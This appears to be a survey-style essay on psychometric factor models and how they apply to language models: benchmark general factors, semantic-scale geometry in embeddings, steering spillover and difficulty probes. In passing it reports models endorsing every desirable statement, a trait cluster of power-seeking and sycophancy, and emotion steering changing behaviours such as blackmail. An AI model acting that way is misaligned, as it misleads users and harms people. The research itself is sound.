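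In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) treats this resemblance as a weakness of Thomson's theory. If any element can contribute to any test, then each element is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Tredoux adds that the theory does not explain why some tests draw on a larger share of the elements than others, or how the mind would divide a problem among them. Thomson rejected the suggestion that he had merely shown g to be composite, because he thought its causes were too tangled to separate. In 1950 he wrote that the dispute would disappear if people treated factors only as statistical coefficients, possibly no more real than a cost-of-living index.

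The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also criticized the sampling theory on empirical grounds. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although the theory implies that they draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards are clearly related tasks, but they correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes causes very specific impairments. In their 2017 review of intelligence models, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

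More correlations of the same kind can't distinguish a factor model from Thomson's model, because Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to the same correlations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes this in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) and suggests the idea of a geometric test instead. People's expected scores on all the tests must lie along a line if there is one factor, but not if there are a large number of elements, as in Thomson's model. Measurement noise would make this test hard to carry out.

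### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation, from *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), is that abilities may support one another as a child develops. This requires neither a general factor nor shared elements. For example, better short-term memory helps a child acquire better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The paper compares the mind to a lake. Clean water, plants and fish may all do well in the same lakes because each helps the others, without a single "lake quality" behind them.

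In their mutualism model, each ability x_i grows according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here a_i is the speed of growth, K_i is the level that the ability would reach alone, and M_ij is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

In one simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 abilities. Every ability helped every other equally (M_ij = 0.05), and the abilities' limits, K_i, were independent. The abilities had correlations close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. A second simulation had a real common source, with limits correlated at 0.5 and no mutual help, and its results were nearly the same. According to the 2017 review, when all the interactions are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same covariances as one factor with equal loadings.

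Solving the equation for these values shows where the factor comes from:

x_i = (K_i + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability depends on its own limit and on the total of all the limits, so the expected correlation between any two abilities is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. The total affects every ability through the interactions, although no part of the model stores it. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that one person may do well because of an exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language, whereas in Spearman's model equal performance reflects an equal g.

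The model can also produce the more complicated structure of real intelligence test scores. In a simulation where abilities strengthened each other more within four groups (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the scores fitted a factor model with four group factors and a general factor above them.

### How much of a total is general

Researchers often describe such data with a bifactor model, in which each score depends on a general factor, on one group factor and on a part of its own:

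x_i = λ_i × general + γ_i × group + e_i

The factors are uncorrelated with one another. Omega hierarchical (ω_h) is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total

Many researchers report Cronbach's alpha instead. For k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Alpha rises when the items correlate more on average and when there are more of them, but it does not depend on which items correlate. For example, a questionnaire might have six questions about punctuality and six about liking spicy food. Each question has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.6 with the others on its topic and at zero with those on the other topic. The total has a variance of 48, so alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/48) = 0.82. Many researchers would call that good reliability, although the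 total mixes two unrelated things and ω_h is zero.

If we replace the questions about spicy food with questions about tidiness, and questions on different topics correlate at 0.2, alpha rises to 0.88. Each question now has a loading of √0.2 on the general factor, which accounts for 28.8/62.4 of the total's variance, so ω_h is 0.46.

Training a language model to be agreeable can also inflate alpha. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, notes that such training can lead a model to endorse nearly every socially desirable statement. Its answers then correlate highly and appear to have a single general factor. The review also cites evidence that a model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert.

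Omega hierarchical (ω_h) is more informative than alpha, but it does not identify a cause either. Ten of Thomson's tests with p = 0.5 would have an ω_h of about 0.91. ω_h can still help test explanations that make predictions about development. In the mutualism model, abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they grow, so g should strengthen during childhood. Gilles Gignac tested this prediction on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013). He found only a weak rise in ω_h up to about age ten, and much or all of it seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests at different ages. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism. Van der Maas and his colleague Kees-Jan Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong.

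### From a reliable score to a valid one

A reliable total score may still measure something other than the attribute it is named after. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when a test is meant to measure an attribute no one can observe directly, such as anxiety, researchers need a network of predictions to justify that interpretation. A theory specifies what should raise or lower the attribute and what the attribute should affect, and researchers check whether the scores fit these predictions.

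In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check that requires at least two traits and two methods. Suppose researchers measure children's curiosity and politeness, each by questionnaire and by teachers' reports. A high correlation between the two measures of curiosity would be convergent evidence. A lower correlation between curiosity and politeness, even when both are measured by questionnaire, would be discriminant evidence. If the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.7 while the two curiosity scores correlate at 0.3, the questionnaire probably measures mostly something else, perhaps a habit of giving flattering answers. Klein's restaurant probes failed a check of this kind, because the "service" score changed when only the opinion of the food was changed.

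Under a stricter condition that Denny Borsboom and colleagues set in 2004, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Lin applies this condition to language models. A model can endorse "I worry about the future", and its answers can have excellent psychometric statistics, even if nothing in the model corresponds to human anxiety.

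Psychologists also disagree about when they may add up answers. In *Thinking Twice about Sum Scores* (2020), Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf argued that an unweighted sum is itself a restrictive measurement model. It corresponds to a one-factor model with equal loadings and equal error variances. They argued that researchers who add up answers without checking whether that model fits may reach different conclusions from those who estimate the loadings.

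Keith Widaman and William Revelle replied in *Thinking Thrice about Sum Scores* (2023) that sums often have a solid psychometric basis and are frequently adequate for research. A sum is also calculated the same way in every study, whereas estimated weights vary from sample to sample. Klaas Sijtsma, Jules Ellis and Borsboom went further in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (2024), pointing out that in many widely used models of test answers, people with higher sums tend to have higher levels of the underlying variable, even if the items differ in quality. They also argued that a sum is ultimately valuable because it predicts events and behaviour that matter in practice.

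These defences justify using a sum, but they do not show that a single variable produced it. The argument about ordering people assumes one underlying variable, and a sum can predict school results or job performance without one. Likewise, a probe for a composite score may be useful for monitoring a network even if the network never computes the composite.

### The same dispute over AI benchmarks

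Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, also have a positive manifold. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size, supported one factor, which they call a general capability factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

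Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning and language tasks, and parallel analysis supported five factors. This conflicts less with a general factor than it seems to, because in an ordinary factor analysis the largest of the five accounted for 72% of the variance they explained together. Parallel analysis also keeps factors that are larger than those in random data, which shrink as the sample grows. With thousands of models, it therefore keeps minor factors that it would discard with 156.

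Kearns considers the dominant factor a stand-in for model size. He built a model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the curve without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so size cannot be what split the dominant factor. Size does explain part of the positive manifold. Subtracting the scores that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

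Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for convergent evidence. They adapted three neuropsychological tests, in which a model solves visual puzzles, searches boxes for hidden tokens, or sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 benchmarks. Two of the tests correlated less strongly with benchmarks meant to demand the same ability, the box search at 0.43 and the card sorting at 0.24, across ten models. With so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.43 runs from about −0.27 to 0.83. The visual puzzles correlated at 0.87 with their matching benchmarks, but across only six models.

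In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) extended the method from capabilities to character traits. They used instructions, examples and two kinds of further training to push three language models towards particular traits, such as narcissism or cooperation, and measured how the other traits changed. They treated each altered version of a model like a person in an intelligence study. The study covered 19 traits and 73 to 89 versions of each model.

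Three factors emerged. One joined narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. Another contrasted agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. The last joined honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The loadings were similar across models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 for every factor, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled data. The number of factors was less stable. Parallel analysis supported three factors for two of the models and four for the other, but only one or two when it was limited to the versions fine-tuned on examples of a trait.

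### Differences between individuals and variables inside one

A factor that explains how individuals differ need not exist inside any of them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accepted that the relation between a latent variable and test scores can be causal, but argued that in models of differences between people, this causal relation does not apply to the individual. A claim about causes within a person needs a model of processes within that person. Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credited Weinberger with making clear that using such models requires strong assumptions.

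For example, a larger training budget can make an AI model better at mathematics, programming and reading long documents. The budget is then a real common cause of the correlations between benchmark scores, but none of the models contains a variable for it. Conversely, if every model represented the difficulty of a problem equally well, that variable would contribute nothing to the differences between models, and a factor analysis of their scores would miss it.

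Probing studies usually examine one network on many inputs, such as maths problems or requests. Those inputs are the population, so a factor in the annotators' ratings describes how the inputs differ, not variables in the network.

Hunter and colleagues examined activations inside a network, using an earlier set of traits and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They fine-tuned 24 versions, one for each trait, and measured how each version's average activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, mainly because fine-tuning moved every version in a shared direction regardless of the trait. After they removed that shared direction, the shifts for behaviourally opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in the earlier data, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.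 However, neutral prompts may do little to elicit the traits, so the other factors could still have counterparts in activations that the experiment did not record.

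## Rated word meaning: many scales, a few shared axes

Psychologists have had people rate the same words on dozens of scales, and every language model has vectors for those words. Researchers can therefore compare the factors behind the ratings with directions inside a single network. They cannot do this with benchmark scores.

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate a word on scales between opposite adjectives, such as kind and cruel. Each scale usually has seven points, with a neutral one in the middle. In one early study, described in *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026), 100 students rated 20 nouns on 50 scales, including clean–dirty, brave–cowardly and bass–treble.

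Factor analysis of such ratings usually yields three factors, which Osgood named evaluation, potency and activity. *Observer Bias*, a 2014 study of how temperament affects the ratings, lists kind–cruel under evaluation, strong–weak under potency and fast–slow under activity. *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* (Fennell and Baddeley, 2013) reports that the three factors capture about half of the variance in ratings across many languages and cultures, and that evaluation is the largest. It adds that what the factors measure is still far from clear.

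Different axes can also describe the same ratings. Dodds and colleagues analysed about 20,000 English words scored for valence, arousal and dominance, emotion research's counterparts of evaluation, activity and potency. Valence and dominance are supposed to be independent, but their scores correlated at 0.49. The two largest uncorrelated dimensions were goodness, with 56% of the variance, and aggression, with 35%. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gave power and danger, with 45.5% each. Both pairs describe the same plane, but Dodds and colleagues prefer power and danger because they better match how often people use the words in real texts.

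Some sets of words do not give three factors. In *Passive victim*, a 2017 study of labels for women who had been raped, English and German speakers rated the labels on 15 scales. A single factor explained about 45% of the variance in each language. The researchers averaged all 15 scales into one score, which had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9, and described the score as a mix of evaluation, potency and activity.

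### Directions built from antonyms

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's structure in Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used a survey of 1,750 Americans in which each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. They dropped words that the models split into several tokens, and scales that were redundant or hard to measure, which left 301 words and 28 scales.

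They examined the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its starting vector before any layer has processed it. For each scale they chose ten pairs of antonyms, for instance good–bad and great–awful, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

d = (1/10) × Σ (positive_j − negative_j) / ‖positive_j − negative_j‖

Dividing by the length gives every pair equal weight. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. No human ratings go into d, so a match with the survey does not come from fitting a probe to the survey ratings. The scores' correlations with the human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

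The scales also related to one another in the model much as they did in the survey. For Gemma-3-12B, Kozlowski and colleagues compared the correlation between each pair of scales in the survey with the correlation between the same pair in the model. Across pairs, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82 when the model's were calculated over the survey's words and at 0.73 when they were calculated over its whole vocabulary. The cosines between the scales' directions, which do not depend on which words are scored, correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

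Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' 28 scores. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for 11% in theory and about 16% in a sample of 301 words. The first component was clearly evaluation in all three models, and the third was roughly activity. The second was what Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy, rather than potency. Its main scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other.

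Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening the vocabulary's vectors, a rescaling that LEACE applies before erasure and that other researchers use to separate features before steering. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between directions carries meaning. The overlap does help predict the ratings, but so would any overlap that mirrors correlations between the human scales, whether or not the model uses it.

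Finally, they moved each word's vector along one scale and measured how the model judged the word on the others. They added a vector 35% as long as the word's own, then rescaled the result to the original length. For example, they might push "winter" towards beautiful and ask whether the model associates it more with "kind" or "cruel". They measured the probability of "kind" as a share of the combined probability of both words, averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair.

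The off-target effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

### The same scales in the middle layers

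An embedding matrix contains only a model's initial representations of tokens, before its layers process them. Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the comparison in the residual stream, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Results were similar for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

This time they could use all 360 words in the survey, on 32 scales. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. They built the axes from ten antonym pairs as before, but without dividing each difference by its length. Correlations between the words' positions on the axes and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to just over 0.8.

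Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions. Kozlowski and Boutyline also ran the analysis on the 32 axis vectors themselves. This is a harder test because the choice of rated words cannot create the overlap. Here, three components explained more than 45% of the variance in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% for perpendicular axes.

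The human and model factor loadings matched closely on the first component, evaluation, but did not match well on the second or third. They matched well overall when Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis, which can rotate and stretch both sets of three components to find the best agreement. The ratings and the model therefore share roughly the same three-dimensional subspace, but not Osgood's particular axes within it.

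Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the models by adding an axis, scaled to a third of the activations' length, to the activations at the positions of the rated word. Spillover onto other scales again followed the cosine between axes. It was much weaker in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but the effect on the intended scale was also about ten times weaker. They therefore attribute the weak spillover to the larger model's resistance to steering rather than to more independent features. The larger model's first three components also account for a smaller share of the variance, which suggests that its axes may overlap somewhat less.

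### Averaging within one axis and across three

We can use these results to work out where a composite score would lie. Suppose evaluation, potency and activity are perpendicular axes, and each scale's direction has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along one of these axes and 0.6 along a direction unique to that scale.

An "overall goodness" score might average four evaluative scales, such as good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and healthy–sick. Averaging leaves the shared component at 0.8, while the four specific components partly cancel and shrink to 0.3. The cosine between the average and the evaluation axis is 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.3²), or 0.94, so the score measures almost nothing but evaluation.

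Averaging the kind–cruel, strong–weak and fast–slow ratings gives a direction whose cosine with each of the three axes is only 0.46. A nurse rated 7 for kindness and 4 for both strength and speed would have the same average as a tornado rated 1, 7 and 7. A probe could still recover this average, as it can any sum of parts that it can recover separately.

Lying close to an axis is weak evidence that goodness is one feature and the other average is not, because an analyst can rotate the axes, as Dodds and colleagues did. The size of the first component also depends on the questionnaire. In this example, evaluation accounts for 33% of the variance between the directions if 14 of 28 scales are evaluative, but 10% if only four are, even though the model is the same.

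The goodness score also leaves out each scale's specific component, which distinguishes a kind person from a beautiful one. In the Gemma models, 45% to 60% of the variance lay outside the first three components. Some of it must be noise, because the directions were built from only ten word pairs, but the rest would fit a general-plus-specific structure with several shared axes instead of one.

### What word statistics can produce

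Much of this geometry can arise without a network that uses it. Before large language models, researchers trained word vectors only on which words occur near one another. These vectors have no later layers that could use an evaluation variable. Grand, Blank and colleagues projected such vectors onto lines for features like size and danger, and recovered human knowledge of those features. Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that word vectors matched survey data, on average, across seventeen dimensions of social meaning, though better for gender than for race.

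Even simple counts recover some of the first factor, evaluation. Fennell and Baddeley counted the blog posts in which a word appeared together with good words, such as "generous", or bad ones, such as "cruel". Across 972 words, the good-word share of these counts correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of evaluation. The best single count for activity had a correlation of only 0.27 in magnitude. Fennell and Baddeley interpret evaluation as a summary of past rewards, but the counts also show that a learner could pick up some of it from text.

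Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's main result is that valence and arousal organise the emotion directions, and that steering along the emotion directions changes behaviours such as blackmail. As evidence that the directions represent emotions and not just emotion words, Anthropic used stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion.

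*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with new stories and averaged static word vectors. These vectors also identified the emotion, even on new topics. A story about a desperate man need not contain the word "desperate", because words about arrest, unemployment and divorce often occur near "desperate" in other text. So a probe's success on such stories does not show that a model represents emotions in any stronger sense than word associations do, though this objection does not apply to the steering results.

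### What steering adds

Both word-rating studies changed only the rated word's vectors, and later processing produced the answer, so the model does use information along these directions. It is harder to tell whether it uses three shared variables or many separate ones that overlap, because either would produce spillover in proportion to the cosine.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. If d_i and d_j have length 1, adding d_i to the activations changes their projection onto d_j by d_i · d_j, which is the cosine. At a cosine of 0.7, the projection onto d_j moves 70% as far as the projection onto d_i. In the example above, two evaluative scales have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so adding the "kind" direction moves the model's beauty judgement by 0.64 if that judgement depends on the whole beauty direction. The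 judgement moves by the same amount if it depends only on a shared evaluation variable, with a weight of 0.8, because adding the "kind" direction moves that variable by 0.8.

The remainder test, which Kuli used on emotions, can separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues ran a version of it for four values that an answer about climate change might emphasise, such as accuracy or social justice. Their correction multiplies the requested strengths by the inverse of the matrix of cosines, so a push towards one value has no component along the other three.

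Another model compared steered and unsteered answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It judged that the steered answer emphasised the intended value more in 55.2% of comparisons without the correction and 56.8% with it. For the other three values, the figure fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, perhaps because an answer that emphasises one value has less room for the rest. Steering therefore still had an effect after the overlap was removed, as one would expect if each value has a part it doesn't share with the others. But the effect was small, and there was no sign of it for concern about future generations, where the corrected figure was 48.8%.

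The overlap also depends on how researchers build the directions. Pan and colleagues' steering directions for four values in Llama-3.1-8B had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. Logistic probes for the same values had cosines below 0.20 with one another and below 0.1 with the steering directions. Some of the overlap between steering directions comes from subtracting the same neutral average from each, as with Kuli's emotions in Moshi. Using differences between antonyms avoids that problem.

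Spillover can also occur between perpendicular axes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built a valence axis and an arousal axis for Llama 3.1-8B and made them perpendicular. Across 44,728 words, positions on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Steering towards positive valence raised the valence of the model's writing by 0.75 on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate model. It also raised arousal by 0.49, almost the same as steering along the arousal axis (0.50).

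Steering towards negative valence also raised arousal by 0.22, whereas steering along the arousal axis hardly changed valence. The cosine between the two axes cannot predict this pattern, because it is the same whichever axis is steered and implies that reversing the steering reverses its effect on the other rating. Sun and colleagues point out that people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. The rise in arousal may therefore come from the meaning of the text the model writes, rather than from a shared variable in its activations.

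Arousal steering gives better evidence of separate variables, because it changed the intensity of the writing but not its pleasantness. To get comparable evidence for evaluation, a study would need to remove the evaluation axis, push a word towards "kind", and check whether the model judges it kinder but no more beautiful. The two studies of word ratings steered only along whole scales, so their results fit either explanation.

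## Problem difficulty as a single score

The survey of word meanings had a separate rating for every scale, but difficulty is usually measured as a single score. Researchers record who solved each problem, compute one number from the results and fit a probe to it, so the data do not show whether a problem was hard because it needed many steps, unusual knowledge or careful reading.

### How item response theory produces one number

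Many difficulty scores come from item response theory, a standard method for scoring educational tests. It estimates each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability and b is the problem's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. With a = 1, a solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a solver two units better has an 88% chance. A simpler version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every problem. The solvers can be people or, as in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), language models.

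Each solver has only one ability score, θ, so the model can't represent that two problems are hard for different people. Suppose ten solvers calculate carefully but know little advanced maths, and ten others know a lot but make slips in long calculations. The two groups do equally well on the test overall, so everyone has an ability of 0.

| Problem | Calculators who solve it | Well-read solvers who solve it | b |
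|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculation | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Obscure theorem | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |

When every solver attempts every problem, a problem's difficulty b in the Rasch model depends only on how many solvers succeed. Here half the solvers solve each problem, so both problems get b = 0. The calculators' results alone would give −1.39 for the long calculation and +1.39 for the theorem, and the other group's results would give the reverse.

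*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a multidimensional version that can represent the difference. Each solver has several abilities, each problem has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of abilities replaces θ. In the example, the calculators would have 1.39 for calculation and −1.39 for knowledge, and the well-read solvers would have the opposite. If one problem draws only on calculation and the other only on knowledge, this model reproduces the table exactly. Both problems still have a difficulty of 0, but their weights differ, and a probe trained only on b is not trained on those weights.

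The loss matters less if solvers who are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough to describe language models, because their shared training on internet text dominates their performance on very different benchmarks. This can be true even if some subjects are harder than others. Engineering had the highest median difficulty on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, but *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) points out that a single ability could still underlie all the subjects if the same models did well in each.

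*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that a statistical model with one ability cannot test that assumption. One way to test it is to compare abilities estimated separately for each subject. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo fitted separate Rasch models to 32 language models' answers on programming, maths and logic problems. The programming and maths abilities they list correlate at about 0.75, so one ability describes most of the differences between these models but not all of them. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was slightly better at maths than GPT-4o (2.09 against 1.75) but much worse at programming (−5.66 against −2.59). According to the Rasch model, GPT-4o's odds of solving any given programming problem were more than 20 times Qwen's.

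Different difficulty scores for the same problems also agree only moderately. The difficulties estimated from these 32 models had rank correlations of 0.55 with ratings from the programming contest site Codeforces, 0.42 with the five levels of the maths dataset MATH, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in the logic problems. Two probes for "difficulty" can therefore be trained to predict quite different scores.

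### Probes on 60 models

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, by William Lugoloobi and Chris Russell, is the broadest of these probing studies, covering 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used 500 problems from each of three sets: AMC, an American maths competition for school students; Codeforces; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The difficulty scores for AMC came from applying item response theory to students' results. Those for Codeforces also came from human performance, but those for GSM8K came from language models' results. The best probes reached Spearman correlations with these scores of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

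Larger models gave somewhat better probes. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

where ρ is the probe's correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model ten times larger would thus close about 14%, 10% and 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of this gap on AMC and only 12% on GSM8K.

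The smallest models were close to the best on AMC. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B reached 0.84. If a model this small represents most of the information the probe uses, that information probably does not depend on being able to solve competition problems.

Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But GSM8K and AMC contain different problems, and GSM8K's school problems may cover a narrower range of difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need both human and model difficulty scores for the same problems.

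### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made that comparison on AMC. For each problem they had the human difficulty score and the share of a model's attempts that succeeded. They fitted a probe for each score to activations recorded before the model began to answer. They also fitted a TF-IDF baseline, which uses only the words in the problem and gives more weight to rare ones. The table gives Spearman correlations, with GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning-effort settings.

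| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Probes predict human difficulty more accurately than they predict the model's success, even on the same problems. The two scores also diverge as GPT-OSS reasons for longer. The correlation between the success probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

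At every effort setting, the success probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures more accurately than the human difficulty scores did, where a failure meant that the most common of five answers was wrong. A probe that measured only human difficulty, with added noise, should not be able to do this, so the activations contain at least two kinds of information that researchers call difficulty. The falling correlation is not enough to show that the success probe measures something other than human difficulty, because a noisy probe for human difficulty would also correlate poorly with it.

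The model's own success probably becomes harder to read at least partly because of the scores themselves. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the cause is reasoning changing the representation, but they estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of scoring five out of five, the same score as a problem it never fails. The more problems a model solves nearly every time, the less its scores distinguish them. The baseline that uses only words also deteriorated, from 0.42 to 0.25, although it has no access to the activations.

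The length of GPT-OSS's reasoning tracked how hard people find a problem more closely than it tracked the model's own chance of failure. The model wrote more on problems that are hard for people, even when it solved them reliably, and this pattern was stronger at higher reasoning effort. Information related to human difficulty may therefore affect how long the model reasons, but a correlation cannot establish that.

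Lugoloobi and Russell saw a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The probe for human difficulty on AMC stayed stable or improved during training, while the probe for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half its performance in early and middle layers. But the GSM8K scores came from other language models, so they did not reflect the trained model's improvement.

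Language models do not necessarily judge well how difficult a question is for people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models rated the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. The best, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with the true levels, where 1 is perfect, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. One explanation is that a capable model judges difficulty by how easily it can answer the question. The study used reading questions rather than maths problems, so it does not show that the same model can represent human difficulty in its activations and still misreport it.

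### Topic, wording and length

Weighted word counts can predict human difficulty without any neural network, which raises a problem for every probe of it. The words-only row in the table shows correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. When squared, these mean that word counts account for about 52% of the variation in the problems' ranks, compared with 76% for the best probe. A word like "logarithm" may identify both a topic and the age of the students who usually meet it. The length of the problem reached a correlation of only 0.15, so a probe looks much more impressive when compared with length alone than when compared with words.

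Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tested how much of a probe's success remains after controlling for three confounds: the problem's topic, its length and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. They trained probes on DeepMath, a set of maths problems with difficulty ratings, and calculated partial correlations, which measure how well the probe tracks difficulty with these confounds held fixed.

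| Model | Correlation with difficulty | After controls for topic, length and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Topic probably accounts for most of the fall. Based on the study's other correlations, controlling for uncertainty alone would leave a correlation of 0.79 to 0.84. Length had a correlation of only 0.002 with difficulty for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model with the largest fall.

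Advanced topics may be hard because they need more knowledge, so controlling for topic may remove one component of difficulty along with the confound. But a probe that mainly detects topic would give similar scores to an easy and a hard problem in topology, so it would not be measuring difficulty in general.

Another result from the same study is more favourable to the probes. Lee, Yin and colleagues applied them without retraining to 500 problems from MATH. The probes' scores correlated with the dataset's five difficulty levels at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.25 for the three models, in table order. Within the dataset's seven subjects, the correlations averaged almost the same (0.49, 0.43 and 0.22). Broad subject therefore cannot explain how the probes order MATH problems, although narrower topics within algebra or geometry still could.

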